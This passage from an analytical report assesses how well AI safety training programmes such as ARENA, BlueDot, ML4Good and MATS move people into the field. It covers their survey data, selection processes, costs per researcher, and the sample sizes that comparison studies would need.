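Such mistakes seem likely, because research experience is a poor measure of commitment to alignment. A doctoral student in machine learning might never have thought about alignment until a friend talked her into attending. If she then moved into the field, she would clearly have switched fields, but Arb's method would exclude her because of her earlier research. The same method would count a philosophy graduate as a convert if he first published after the camp, even if he had been trying to enter alignment for three years. BlueDot's application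 forms would have classified both more accurately.

Holton and Yagudin acknowledge much of this. They warn that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who become much more involved afterwards might have done so anyway. They also had no figures for similar people who did not attend. If 4 in every 101 such people had begun publishing on AI safety during the same years, the camp would account for only half of the eight.

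Holton expected to find that virtually everyone had already been on the way to AI safety, and was surprised by how many researchers seemed to owe their position to the camp. His change of mind makes the finding somewhat more convincing. But he changed his mind because of career histories and survey answers, which are the same kind of evidence as the stories about the phage course.

Arb also had a conflict of interest, which the assessment discloses. The camp's organisers had commissioned the work, and Arb's two directors were alumni of the camp with friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but Yagudin, his fellow director Gavin Leech and the organisers were all invited to comment before publication. Leech was also one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, and the assessment presents him as a typical example. Without him, the survey figure would be three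 of 23 instead of four of 24. Removing him would not change the main estimate, which rests on the publication search, and the assessment includes the unflattering 1.6%. But the decisions about which 13 of the 21 people to remove would be more reassuring if they came from a firm not run by alumni.

### What each added researcher cost

The camp's organisers had proposed annual budgets of $60,000 to $300,000, and Holton and Yagudin assumed about 100 participants. The first two rows of the table show the cost they calculated per researcher who would not otherwise have joined. The third row is calculated the same way from the lowest survey figure.

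| Participants converted | Cost of each at $60,000 a year | Cost of each at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,500 | $187,500 |

The assessment's summary gives a range of $12,000 to $30,000. The lower end combines the small budget with the low conversion rate, and the upper end combines the large budget with the high one. These are reasonable middle cases, but a funder who knows the budget would do better to use the column for that budget. At $300,000, the cost is $30,000 only if the camp converts a tenth of its participants. The calculation also applies the conversion rate from past online camps to future ones, which may be larger or attract different people.

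Holton and Yagudin compare these costs with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund that pay people to build their skills in AI safety. Such grants averaged $53,000 a year. Even if every grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field, the camp would cost about the same or less per researcher. But some people may need a year on a grant after the camp before they can do useful research, and adding them to the field then costs the price of both. Holton and Yagudin describe training at different stages as complementary.

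BlueDot and Arb measured different things, so it means little that BlueDot's conversion rate of 6% (20 students) falls within Arb's range for the camp. BlueDot counted people with no stated plans who later had full-time work of any kind in AI safety. Arb counted people with little research background who later published at least once, which doesn't necessarily mean they had a lasting career.

Neither evaluation estimated the value of the work the added people went on to do. Holton and Yagudin thought research quality was too hard to assess. They also pointed out that if the field is short of money rather than people, producing more researchers will not advance it. In that case, some of the people who switched would be competing with other newcomers for the same grants, and each addition to the field would cost more than any figure in the table.

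### ARENA on the first day and the last

ARENA is a full-time course in London that teaches programmers the technical skills for alignment research. It lasts five weeks, of which the first is optional and the last is for a project. Staff survey participants before the first day and on the final day, and ask many of the same questions both times. The table combines ARENA's results for September 2025 with those for the cohort that started in January 2026. Ratings are averages out of 10, and an arrow separates answers from before and after the course.

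| Question or outcome | September 2025 (27 people) | January 2026 (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in analysing what happens inside AI models | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 |
| Confidence in training models by reward | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 |
| Confidence in testing language models | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 |
| Confidence that AI safety is the right career | 7.7 → 8.4 | 8.3 → 8.7 |
| In a stronger position to contribute to the field | 8.7 | 9.1 |
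| Enjoyment | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Confirmed offers of full-time safety work | 4 | none reported |
| Applying for such work or planning to | 23 | 24 or 25 |

ARENA participants' confidence in their skills rose by roughly three points, while their confidence in the career rose by less than one. They had little room to become more committed. ARENA's first selection criterion is how likely an applicant is to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development, and it advertises through the 80,000 Hours job board and the field's online channels. Many in the January cohort were software engineers who already hoped to move into the field, and three were already AI safety researchers.

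Selection changed the career answers about as much as the course did. Confidence rose from 7.7 to 8.4 in the September cohort and from 8.3 to 8.7 in the January cohort, so the 0.6-point difference between the cohorts at the start was similar in size to the gains during the course. Most or all of the improvement in final scores, from 8.4 to 8.7, could come from admitting people who were already more confident, though someone who saw only those scores might attribute it to better teaching.

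Satisfaction is even weaker evidence about careers, and a score of 9.7 gives almost no information about who will get a job. Enjoyment rose between the two cohorts, while confirmed offers fell from four to none reported. The second course wasn't necessarily worse for people's careers, since four of its participants were in hiring processes on the last day, and a difference of a few offers could easily be luck.

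The four offers in September are also weak evidence of a course effect. ARENA counts offers to continue or start full-time safety work, so these four may not all be field switches. Hiring often takes longer than five weeks, so some of these people had probably applied before they arrived. In January, one participant said that being at ARENA had led directly to a hiring process. That is better evidence than an unexplained offer, but it concerns one person, and the process had not yet led to a job.

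Participants' estimates suggest that the course mainly speeds up learning. The January cohort estimated that learning the four weeks of taught material on their own would have taken 9.4 weeks on average, and the September cohort estimated 10.8. If the January figure is right, ARENA saved each person more than five weeks on average, or about three years of study across the 29 participants. The benefit would be greater if some of them would have given up when studying alone. But these are guesses from people who had just enjoyed the course enormously, and research on how learners misjudge intensive teaching gives reason to doubt them.

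Some of ARENA's September participants said they had overrated their skills at the start because they hadn't yet known how much there was to learn, which would make the measured gains too small. In January, staff therefore asked participants on the last day how accurate their first ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers thought they had been too high, too low and about right. This suggests no consistent error in one direction, but a short test marked by someone else would be much better evidence than a second self-assessment.

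A later follow-up would be even more useful. ARENA could look up its alumni after 18 months, as BlueDot did after two years, and compare them with people it admitted who never came. Nine of the 34 people selected in the January application round could not attend for personal reasons. Like people admitted to a course that is later cancelled, they are a better match for attendees than rejected applicants are. Nine people are far too few to estimate the course's effect, so ARENA would have to combine many cohorts. Some of those who missed a course would also attend a later one, as four people from earlier rounds did in January, which would create the same problem as the women who reapplied to CeMENT.

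### One career, several courses

Alignment courses often recruit from one another. ML4Good (2026), which runs free residential camps for about 20 people, asks applicants to have taken a first step into AI safety, such as completing a BlueDot course. It also lists the MATS fellowship among its alumni's destinations. A person could take BlueDot's course, attend an ML4Good camp, study at ARENA and then start at MATS. If she later got a job in alignment, all four programmes could count her as a successful alumna.

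Programmes can count the same person twice even after excluding people who would have switched anyway. Suppose ten people took both the BlueDot course and the ML4Good camp, and needed both to enter the field. Each programme can truthfully report a course effect of ten people, but a funder who adds the two together will expect 20 new workers and find ten. Adding each worker requires paying for both programmes.

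The opposite error arises when courses can replace each other. Suppose either the course or the camp alone would have been enough to make ten other people switch fields. An evaluator would correctly report that each programme had no effect on them, because they would have switched with the other alone. If the funder closed both programmes because of these results, the field would lose all ten. Evaluations of single courses can't reveal this, because each measures one course's effect with the others still running.

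BlueDot's method is also less informative for courses that people take later in the sequence. Most applicants to ML4Good or ARENA will already say that they want to work in AI safety, some because of an earlier course. Counting only alumni who had no stated plans would therefore exclude almost everyone who took these courses, even though a camp could still have turned an intention into a career. For later courses, an evaluator would do better to ask what applicants had already done, such as whether they had applied for jobs.

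*What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) describes a five-day residential seminar that ML4Good ran with EquiStamp in September for 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals. Recruitment was very different from that of other courses, because the organisers deliberately looked for people with little or no previous contact with AI safety. Presumably far fewer of them were already planning a career in the field, so a later move into it would be stronger evidence of a course effect than the same move by an ARENA participant. But the seminar was mainly for people who would use the knowledge in their existing jobs, for example when assessing an AI supplier's safety claims, so it might achieve its aims without causing any field switches.

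### From a headline figure to a published assessment

BlueDot analyzed its 2022 course in detail but now reports a single figure. According to Longterm Wiki, which saved a copy of BlueDot's homepage in March 2026, 25% of graduates report getting impactful roles within six months of completing a course. BlueDot publishes this figure without defining an impactful role, saying how many graduates it covers or explaining how it collected the answers.

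The new figure of 25% can't be compared with the 36% from 2022. It covers six months instead of two years, and "impactful roles" may include jobs outside AI safety. It also counts only graduates, whereas the 2022 analysis counted everyone who received an offer. If only 200 of the 342 people admitted in 2022 had finished the course, and all 123 of those later in the field were among them, the rate among graduates would have been 62%. The 25% may also include people who were in such roles before they started. BlueDot counted those people separately in 2022, which made the older analysis more informative despite its problems.

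In 2026, after a public audit of 17 alignment programmes found that none had published a comparison group, ML4Good released an impact assessment that it had previously used in a funding application. The assessment gives the response rate to ML4Good's alumni survey and extrapolates from respondents to non-respondents. It also gives a cost per outcome that includes overheads, and discusses the limits of its methods.

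Extrapolating to non-responders requires an assumption about how they differ from responders. Suppose half of a programme's 200 alumni answer a survey, and 40 of them work in AI safety. If non-responders entered the field at the same rate, the total is 80. If they were half as likely to enter it, the total is 60, and the cost per outcome rises by a third. Organisers can check the assumption by looking up a random sample of about 30 non-responders online, which takes much less effort than persuading them to fill in a survey.

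ML4Good chose its outcome measures after the camps took place but before it surveyed the alumni. This gives some protection against reporting whichever measure looks best. Choosing the measures before a cohort begins would protect better, because staff stay in touch with alumni and may already know, for example, that many have found fellowships but few have found permanent jobs.

The cost per outcome is more accurate when it includes overheads, but it still isn't the cost of causing an outcome. If a camp spends £5,000 for every alumnus who enters the field, and a quarter of those alumni would not have entered without it, each field switch it caused cost £20,000. ML4Good has no comparison group to estimate that fraction, but it aims to follow up rejected applicants for its next cohort.

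One cohort will be too small to estimate the effect precisely. With 20 participants and 20 rejected applicants, and switching rates like those in the first invented course, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 31 percentage points either side of the estimate. ML4Good advertised four European camps for the late summer and autumn of 2026, with about 80 places in total. Comparing 80 participants with 80 rejected applicants would reduce the margin to about 15 points, so an estimated effect of 15 points would be on the edge of statistical significance.

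Which rejected applicants are compared with participants also matters. ML4Good can admit everyone who meets a fixed standard, even if that leaves places empty, so a rejection doesn't always mean the course was full. ML4Good would learn most from applicants who narrowly missed the standard, though the field has so many courses that some of these applicants will have taken another one the same autumn.

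## The MATS fellowship: alumni surveys and selection data

A camp for 20 people can't supply a large comparison group, but the MATS fellowship, which ML4Good lists among its alumni's destinations, turns away about 2,000 applicants at a time. MATS has surveyed its own alumni more than once, and in 2026 it published an analysis of how it chooses fellows.

MATS pays people to do AI safety research for about three months under an established researcher, whom it calls a mentor. For summer 2026, MATS offered 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely, with a $15,000 stipend, housing and $12,000 for computing. It also ran a shorter autumn programme, which ended on 4 December, as part of what it describes as a shift to three fellowships a year. This report counts these programmes as intensive courses, though fellows spend most of their time on a research project.

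The fellowship has become much harder to enter. It first took open applications in summer 2022, when it admitted 33% of applicants. That share fell to 15% in winter 2023–24 and 4.3% in summer 2025. In summer 2026 about 2,200 people applied and about 120 (roughly 5.5%) received offers.

The admission rate falls when more weak candidates apply, so a falling rate doesn't prove that fellows have improved. According to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, the number of applicants rose from 878 to 2,210 between winter 2024–25 and summer 2026. Mentors' ratings of their fellows have hardly changed. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. The summer 2025 cohort, which had the 4.3% admission rate, has the lowest average. Mentors may judge fellows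 against other recent fellows, though, in which case the average would stay level even if all fellows improved.

Tighter selection also makes older surveys a poor guide to the present programme. Someone who gets one of 120 places in a pool of 2,200 applicants probably has other ways into the field, so the share of fellows who would have entered it without the fellowship may well have risen since 2022.

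### The survey of 2024

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment: 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Independent research is weaker evidence of a lasting field switch because it often depends on short grants. One alumnus who had lived on such grants now found them too stressful.

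The other 54% of alumni did not reply, and their careers could change the overall figure a great deal:

share of all alumni in alignment = 0.46 × 78% + 0.54 × share of non-respondents in alignment

| Assumption about non-respondents | Their share in alignment | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|---|
| All of them work in alignment | 100% | 90% |
| They did as well as respondents | 78% | 78% |
| They did three quarters as well | 58.5% | 67% |
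| They did half as well | 39% | 57% |
| None of them work in alignment | 0% | 36% |

Only the top and bottom rows are strict limits, and neither is believable. Public profiles suggest that the true figure is closer to 78% than to 57%. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* used the profiles of more than 600 participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, and its preliminary finding is that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. That figure doesn't depend on who answers a survey, but it also covers eight other fellowships, and AI safety is a broader category than alignment.

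None of this shows how many alumni owe their careers to MATS. The survey asked about that mainly in connection with publications.

### "Possibly" and "probably"

In the survey's best-known result, 78% of respondents said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not exist without MATS. The share working on alignment is also 78%, but the publication figure probably describes fewer people. Only 49 of the 72 respondents (68%) had published any alignment research, and the 78% presumably refers to those 49, or about 38 people.

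MATS didn't report how many of the 38 chose "probably" and how many chose "possibly". The difference matters because someone who thinks a paper would most likely have appeared anyway can still honestly say that it "possibly" would not have. Suppose "probably" means an 80% chance that the publication would not have happened without MATS, and "possibly" means a 20% chance. If all 38 people chose "probably", MATS was responsible for about 30 of their publications. If they all chose "possibly", it was responsible for about 8. The combined figure is consistent with either case, and MATS could easily publish the two counts separately.

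Even if we knew for certain whether the fellowship led to a publication, we would know little about whether it changed the fellow's career. A fellow who joins a mentor's project often writes a paper that nobody would otherwise have written, but without the fellowship she might have spent the same months on a different alignment paper and have the same job today. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers discuss their work, so the standard for counting as a publication was also fairly low.

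Ten percent of alumni said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These shares overlap with the 78% because respondents could choose several answers. A fuller copy of the MATS report describes an alumnus who had organised two conferences and ticked "probably no version of this would have happened otherwise", but also ticked that MATS had sped up the outcome by less than six months and by more than six months. Someone who thinks a paper would never have existed has no reason to say that it came out sooner, so the low figures for acceleration don't show that MATS rarely speeds up careers.

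A founder of Apollo Research wrote that it "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". A founder of Timaeus found it very hard to say what would have happened without MATS, but thought that something like its research agenda would probably have arisen anyway, more than a year later. Both answers are self-reports from people who did very well, and Smith, Whalley and Wilcox found that such people tend to rate a programme highly. The Timaeus answer seems more informative because it separates whether the agenda would have arisen from when.

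A few replies suggest the opposite. One alumnus said the experience was slightly negative, made them feel out of place among AI safety researchers and slowed their involvement. This is at least a mild case of a course putting someone off, and anyone who felt that way more strongly would be less likely to answer the organisers' survey.

### Fellows who would have come unpaid

In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Giving up two or three months' pay to do alignment research suggests that someone was already serious about the field. But the 30% doesn't measure the share who would have switched without MATS, since a person might offer to come for nothing because she saw no other way into the field.

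Money and hindsight also affect the answer. When MATS asked some alumni to explain the low stipends they would have accepted, they mentioned savings, other funding and jobs they could return to. They also knew by then how useful the programme had been, whereas an applicant would have had to guess. Many of the other 70% may have been just as committed but had rent to pay. Still, the answer does rule out the stipend as the reason nearly a third of alumni could attend, so if MATS changed their careers, it did so in some other way.

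A question that MATS put to its 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 is more useful. At the start of the programme, it asked them what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS did not exist:

| Most likely activity without MATS | Share of scholars |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| Work at a technology company outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
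| Taking classes | 13% |

Scholars answered the question before they knew how the programme would go, so their later success could not influence their answers. About 37% expected to be doing alignment research anyway. At least one other scholar expected to join Astra, a rival fellowship.

The 37% covers only one winter, and the long-run rate without MATS could be lower or higher. Some people researching alone would have run out of money or given up, while some of those at technology companies would have moved into alignment the following year. The figure still matters for the earlier test of whether a course at least doubled its attendees' switching rate. If 57% of the alumni in the 2024 survey work in alignment, MATS passes only if fewer than about 28% would have done so without it. If the true share is 78%, the limit is 39%. The 37% comes from a later cohort, but if the long-run rate without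 MATS is close to it, the programme either fails the test or barely passes it.

MATS could be worth running even if many of its alumni would have entered alignment without it. If 78% of alumni work in alignment and 45% would have done so anyway, the course effect is 33 percentage points, about twice the effect of the Polish mentoring programme.

### The survey of 2025

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It does not report a response rate, but it counted 446 fellows to date when it advertised the summer 2026 programme, which would put the rate very roughly at 28%, well below the earlier survey's 46%. MATS warns that the respondents are mostly engaged and successful alumni, and advises readers to treat the results as an upper bound on its impact.

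The survey asked how MATS had helped. The number of respondents who chose each answer was:

- greater research or technical skill: 32
- a stronger CV: 30
- professional connections: 24
- a reference from a mentor: 21
- individual support from MATS staff: 13
- something else: 6

Skill was the most common of these answers, though only two more people chose it than the next option. MATS nevertheless wrote in its summary that connections and CVs "dominate the list" and that alumni named skill less often. This makes sense only if one adds up the answers about CVs, connections and references, which gives 75 choices against 32 for skill, but three options together will usually get more choices than one. Skill also ranked higher in the 2024 survey, in which 49% of alumni said MATS had improved their skills in a way that helped with job applications and 38% said it had given them credentials that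 employers could recognise.

The distinction matters because a fellow who learns to run better experiments adds something to the field wherever she works, while having MATS on her CV may only help her beat an equally good candidate who didn't get in. In that case, the course's effect on her career overstates what the field gains, although the credential can still save employers time in finding good people.

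The employment results are harder to use. MATS groups 106 of the respondents by the last cohort they attended and gives the share of each group at an "AI safety org" and at a "frontier lab", meaning a company that builds the most advanced AI models. The safety org share ranges from 83% to 100%, and the frontier lab share from 50% to 100%. In the most recent group, of 18 people, the shares are 94% and 100%, so nearly everyone would have two employers if the categories were separate. Someone on the safety team of a large AI company might count in both, but MATS doesn't define either term alongside the figures. Without those definitions, the frontier lab figures can't be reliably quoted as the share of alumni employed at frontier labs.

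About a third of the 106 people were in the 2025 cohort. They had barely finished the fellowship when they answered, and some may have described it or its extension as their current work.

The survey is more useful when combined with MATS's own list of alumni publications, which includes people who never answer surveys. Of the 63 respondents whose last cohort fell between winter 2023–24 and winter 2024–25, 49 (78%) said they had published since the programme. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* records at least one publication for 146 (73%) of all 199 alumni of those cohorts. If the two sources agree about the 63 respondents, 97 of the 136 non-respondents (71%) had published.

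By this measure, respondents did only slightly better than non-respondents. The comparison is rough because MATS probably updated its list some months after the survey, which gave non-respondents more time to publish, and because respondents may have counted blog posts that the list leaves out. But non-respondents clearly did much more than half as well as respondents, so the 57% in the earlier table looks too pessimistic. Publishing isn't the same as staying in the field, but MATS could check directly whether non-respondents stayed by looking them up online.

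### Applicants who come back

MATS (2026) chose its summer 2026 fellows in three stages. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short. It then scored the remaining applications against written criteria, with research skills counting for half the score on the main technical track. About 600 applicants advanced. Finally, mentors reviewed the people who had applied to work with them and ranked the ones they wanted. The roughly 120 highest-ranked applicants received offers, and about 63 others went on a waiting list.

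About 26% of the applicants had applied to MATS before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares the two groups:

| | Returning applicants | First-time applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by a mentor, all applicants | 86 of 567 (15.2%) | 102 of 1,633 (6.2%) |
| Ranked by a mentor, technical finalists only | 72 of 278 (25.9%) | 75 of 513 (14.6%) |
| Average application score, technical finalists | 2.51 | 2.44 |

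Returning applicants therefore made up a quarter of the pool but 46% of those mentors ranked (86 of 188). If offers followed the same pattern, nearly half of the fellows who started in summer 2026 had already been trying to get in for months or years, so MATS did not introduce them to alignment. Comparing these fellows with members of the public, or even with first-time applicants, would credit MATS with the effects of their persistence.

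Returning applicants may include many people who need help entering the field, since someone who applies a second time has probably spent the intervening months without finding a job she preferred. Their persistence therefore doesn't prove that they would have entered the field anyway. An evaluator would have to find out what happened to the persistent applicants who never got a place.

MATS notes that the gap narrows among finalists, from about 2.4 times the first-timers' rate to 1.8 times, and concludes that mentors did not see the two groups very differently. But 1.8 times is a large difference between groups with almost the same scores. Mentors seem to have noticed something that the scores did not capture, perhaps a better understanding of the field or a stronger wish to work in it. Azoulay and colleagues had to assume that NIH interviewers did not select on such unscored qualities.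 At MATS, the application form at least records who has applied before, so an evaluator can compare returning fellows with returning near-misses. This comparison would be more informative if the form also recorded which cohort they had applied to, because MATS could then check how close they had come to being accepted.

Repeat applications also spoil a simple comparison between fellows and rejected applicants. Some of the people MATS rejected in summer 2026 will get in later, as losers of the CeMENT lottery did, and three programmes a year give them more chances. An intention-to-treat comparison, which groups applicants by the result of a single application, would solve the problem here too.

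### How much luck decides who gets in

Near-miss applicants are a good comparison group if selectors can't tell them apart from the people they admit. MATS has several pieces of evidence on this, and most suggest that luck plays a large part in selection among the top applicants.

MATS compared the application scores of randomly chosen pairs of summer 2026 applicants, one whom a mentor had ranked and one whom no mentor had ranked. It reports that the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time across the whole technical pool, but only 68% of the time among finalists. Random scores would give 50%. The score is good at identifying applicants with almost no chance of being chosen, and much worse at ordering the rest.

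MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests whether applications predict how well fellows do during the fellowship. It covers three cohorts and uses features such as education, a programming test and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores. The features explained 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings among 57 fellows in winter 2024–25, 34% among 67 in summer 2025 and 26% among 55 in winter 2026. MATS summarizes these results as less than 25%, though two of the three figures are higher.

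A model that explains a quarter of the variance in fellows' ratings still has a typical prediction error 87% as large as if the selectors knew nothing about the fellow (√0.75 ≈ 0.87). The two higher figures also overstate how well ratings can be predicted, because a model with seven or more features will fit a small group partly by chance. Seven columns of random numbers would explain about 13% of the variance among 55 people. MATS concludes that ranking people within the top fifth of applicants is "largely guesswork", and both fellows and near-misses come from that group.

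Applications may still be informative despite these figures. Only people who got in have ratings, and they had all done well on the application, so their application results varied little. The same features might predict performance much better across all 2,200 applicants. But the narrow group is the relevant one for a comparison with near-misses.

The ratings are also a crude measure. Mentors score fellows separately on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, but MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in their scores. Some of what the applications fail to predict may be noise in the mentors' opinions.

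A more serious limitation is that predicting good research differs from predicting a field switch. The comparison requires the two groups to have the same average chance of entering the field without MATS, but mentors who are bad at predicting who will do the best research in three months could still be good at spotting who is determined to work in AI safety. The higher ranking of returning applicants suggests that mentors may be able to spot this determination.

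The programming test is the closest thing to a random element in the selection process. Over three cohorts, it predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. If two applicants were equally keen and one was rejected because of a poor test result, the rejected applicant's career would be a fairly good guide to what the other's would have been without the fellowship. The comparison is imperfect because strong programmers may also find it easier to get engineering jobs in the field.

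Past publications are a greater concern. Application features predict moderately well which fellows publish after the programme, and in the two cohorts where reviewers scored applicants' publication records, those scores contributed most to the prediction. Fellows may therefore have the same kind of head start over near-misses that Jacob, Gacad and colleagues found in implementation science, and an evaluator would need to adjust for it.

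The 63 people on the waiting list are the obvious near-misses for summer 2026. They had passed the same screening as the fellows, and mentors had ranked them, but lower. The cut-off for reaching the final stage rests on a single score, but it would be far less useful. Mentors almost never ranked the lowest-scoring finalists, so passing that cut-off barely changed anyone's chance of becoming a fellow. The cut-offs that decided who became a fellow are in individual mentors' separate lists, which an evaluator would have to combine.

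A comparison of 120 fellows with 63 people from the waiting list would have a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, if switching rates were like those in the first invented course. Three cohorts of that size would reduce it to about 9 points. Some people on the waiting list will have received a place after others declined, which would make the comparison slightly less clear. MATS's leadership opposes a lottery, mainly because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows, but mentors could still do so if MATS followed up the waiting list. MATS already has the names of the people on that list and was working on an updated impact analysis in 2026.

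## The 2026 dispute over how to evaluate alignment programmes

Like MATS, other programmes have lists of narrowly rejected applicants whom nobody has followed up. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes that bring people into the field, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison group, whether from a lottery, matching or a follow-up of rejected applicants.

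| Published by the programme | Number out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group | 0 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| Cost per outcome, including overheads | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Thomas-Walters used AI to find the figures and checked each one against the programme's own page. Her table includes only published evidence, so some programmes may have more than they have published.

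Two of her broader statements are slightly overstated. She wrote that every programme rejects a large majority of applicants, but BlueDot made offers to 342 of 450 applicants in 2022. She also wrote that every programme that mentions the counterfactual relies on participants' own estimates, but BlueDot had sorted its students by what they wrote before the course, and AI Safety Camp's outside assessors had searched publication records. Her main finding still stands, because neither programme looked at people who hadn't attended.

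She estimated that at least $70 million had gone into such programmes, and noticed that those with the most money tended to share the fewest details. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that MATS has the most money and tries to share a lot of data. He thought AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because its fundraising was going badly. If he is right, programmes pay for outside evaluation when funders doubt them, and most well-funded programmes have not faced that pressure.

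### A study from records that already exist

Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity study of past applicants. With the details she added in later replies, it would go like this:

1. Choose the outcomes. The main one is whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and a secondary one is whether they have published.
2. Deal with consent. People applied in order to be selected, not studied, so a programme must ask them again or document a legitimate interest in using their data. The analysis should replace names with codes and report on no individual. Future application forms can include a tick-box.
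3. Publish the outcome definitions and the planned analysis, with a date, before anyone sees the data.
4. Take the existing scores from the application database.
5. Look up admitted applicants and near-misses on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. The person who classifies their careers should not know who attended.
6. Pool several programmes, since most are too small to study alone. If too few people scored near the cut-offs, simply compare admitted applicants with near-misses.

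The fifth step is harder than it looks because a LinkedIn profile usually lists the fellowship, so someone else would have to remove that entry first.

A commenter with a background in global health distrusted retrospective studies in general, because a programme could run the analysis privately and share its data only if it liked the result. Publishing the analysis plan in advance doesn't prevent this, since the programme already has the scores and can look up applicants' careers at any time. It would help if programmes committed to sharing their data, and did so before anyone collected the near-misses' outcomes.

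Pooling data across programmes also changes which effect is estimated. The dataset behind *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has over 200 alumni profiles for MATS and 11 for the smallest fellowship, so a pooled average could mostly reflect MATS. Many people apply to several programmes, and someone narrowly rejected by one may be a fellow at another. With pooled records, an evaluator could identify these people and estimate the effect of getting into any programme at all.

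### Two studies that lost their respondents

The nearest completed studies come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. One of them, Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*, describes randomised trials of a nine-week online course and a one-hour advising call for people who wanted careers helping animals. Staff invited 161 of 321 applicants to the course and 68 of 134 to a call, and emailed the others an apology. The course trial would have been almost large enough to detect a 15-point effect on switching if everyone had stayed in it.

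Six months after people applied, staff surveyed them on four measures, including attitudes and career plans. Animal Advocacy Careers found tentative evidence that both services helped, though neither seemed to change attitudes. But people who had been turned away were less likely to answer, so the groups of respondents may no longer have been alike, as randomisation was meant to ensure. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, none statistically significant. David Reinstein, who had given feedback on drafts, doubted that anyone could be confident the services had worked.

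Staff also compared applicants' jobs on LinkedIn with the jobs they had held when they applied, 7.5 to 13 months earlier. These results looked promising too, and they did not depend on who answered a survey. But the ratings were subjective, and most people had not had time to turn a new plan into a job. Reinstein recommended continuing the LinkedIn comparison with a rater who didn't know who had been invited. Thomas-Walters's proposal includes a longer follow-up and a blind rater.

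Only 42 of the 161 people invited to the course finished it. The trial measured the effect of an invitation, which is bound to be smaller than the effect of nine weeks of study.

The other study had no lottery. Fodor and Tidmarsh's *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* (2024) examines a weekend conference on effective altruism in Melbourne in September 2023, which they had helped organise. They surveyed attendees in the weeks before the conference and non-attendees, mostly from a mailing list, in the two months after it. About six months later, they asked both groups the same questions again. The number of respondents fell from 65 to 38 among attendees and from 69 to 40 among non-attendees, a loss of about 42% in each group.

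Fodor and Tidmarsh compared how the two groups changed on 20 measures, such as events attended, friends in the movement and applications for jobs in it. Only donations differed significantly, rising by AU$43 among attendees and falling by AU$1,263 among the others. This gap may reflect the timing of the surveys rather than an effect of the conference. Some Australians donate once a year, just before the tax year ends in June, and only the first survey's six-month window included June. Without those donors, the gap shrank from AU$1,306 to AU$341 and was no longer significant.

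The study could easily have missed real effects. According to a power calculation posted in reply, it had a 23% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 points on its answer scales and would have needed about 200 people per group for an 80% chance. The groups also differed from the start. Attendees averaged 12.9 friends in the movement, while non-attendees averaged 4.9. People who were accepted to the conference but didn't go would have been a better comparison group, but there were too few of them. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested pooling such people across many conferences, much as Thomas-Walters wants to pool fellowships. The whole evaluation cost about AU$10,000.

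### How many applicants it would take

Suppose a fellowship raises the share of people in the field from 45% to 60%, as in the first invented course. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, a simple comparison of two equal groups needs:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55] / 0.15² ≈ 170

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A cut-off study needs more people, about 680 per group, even if everyone admitted attends and nobody else does. This is because, when scores are evenly spread, the height of each fitted line at the cut-off has four times the variance of the group's average.

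The table gives the chance of detecting the 15-point effect, assuming equal numbers of admitted applicants and near-misses.

| People per group | Simple comparison | Cut-off study |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (one ARENA cohort) | 22% | 9% |
| 120 (one MATS summer cohort) | 65% | 22% |
| 170 | 80% | 29% |
| 680 | over 99% | 80% |

ARENA would need about 23 cohorts to run its own cut-off study, and MATS would need about six. Thomas-Walters accepted that most programmes are too small to run one alone. Her figure of 60 fellows for MATS was out of date by summer 2026, so MATS is better placed to run a study than she thought.

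The number of participants a study needs depends heavily on the size of the effect. If 78% of MATS alumni work in the field and only 45% of near-misses do, about 30 people per group would be enough for a simple comparison, and about 120 for a cut-off study. If the effect is half the size in the table, each study would need roughly four times as many people. A modest study could therefore test a claim that a programme transforms careers, but it could not tell a small benefit from none. One commenter worried that readers would take a non-significant result to mean that a programme had failed. Reporting the range of effects that fit the data would make that mistake less likely.

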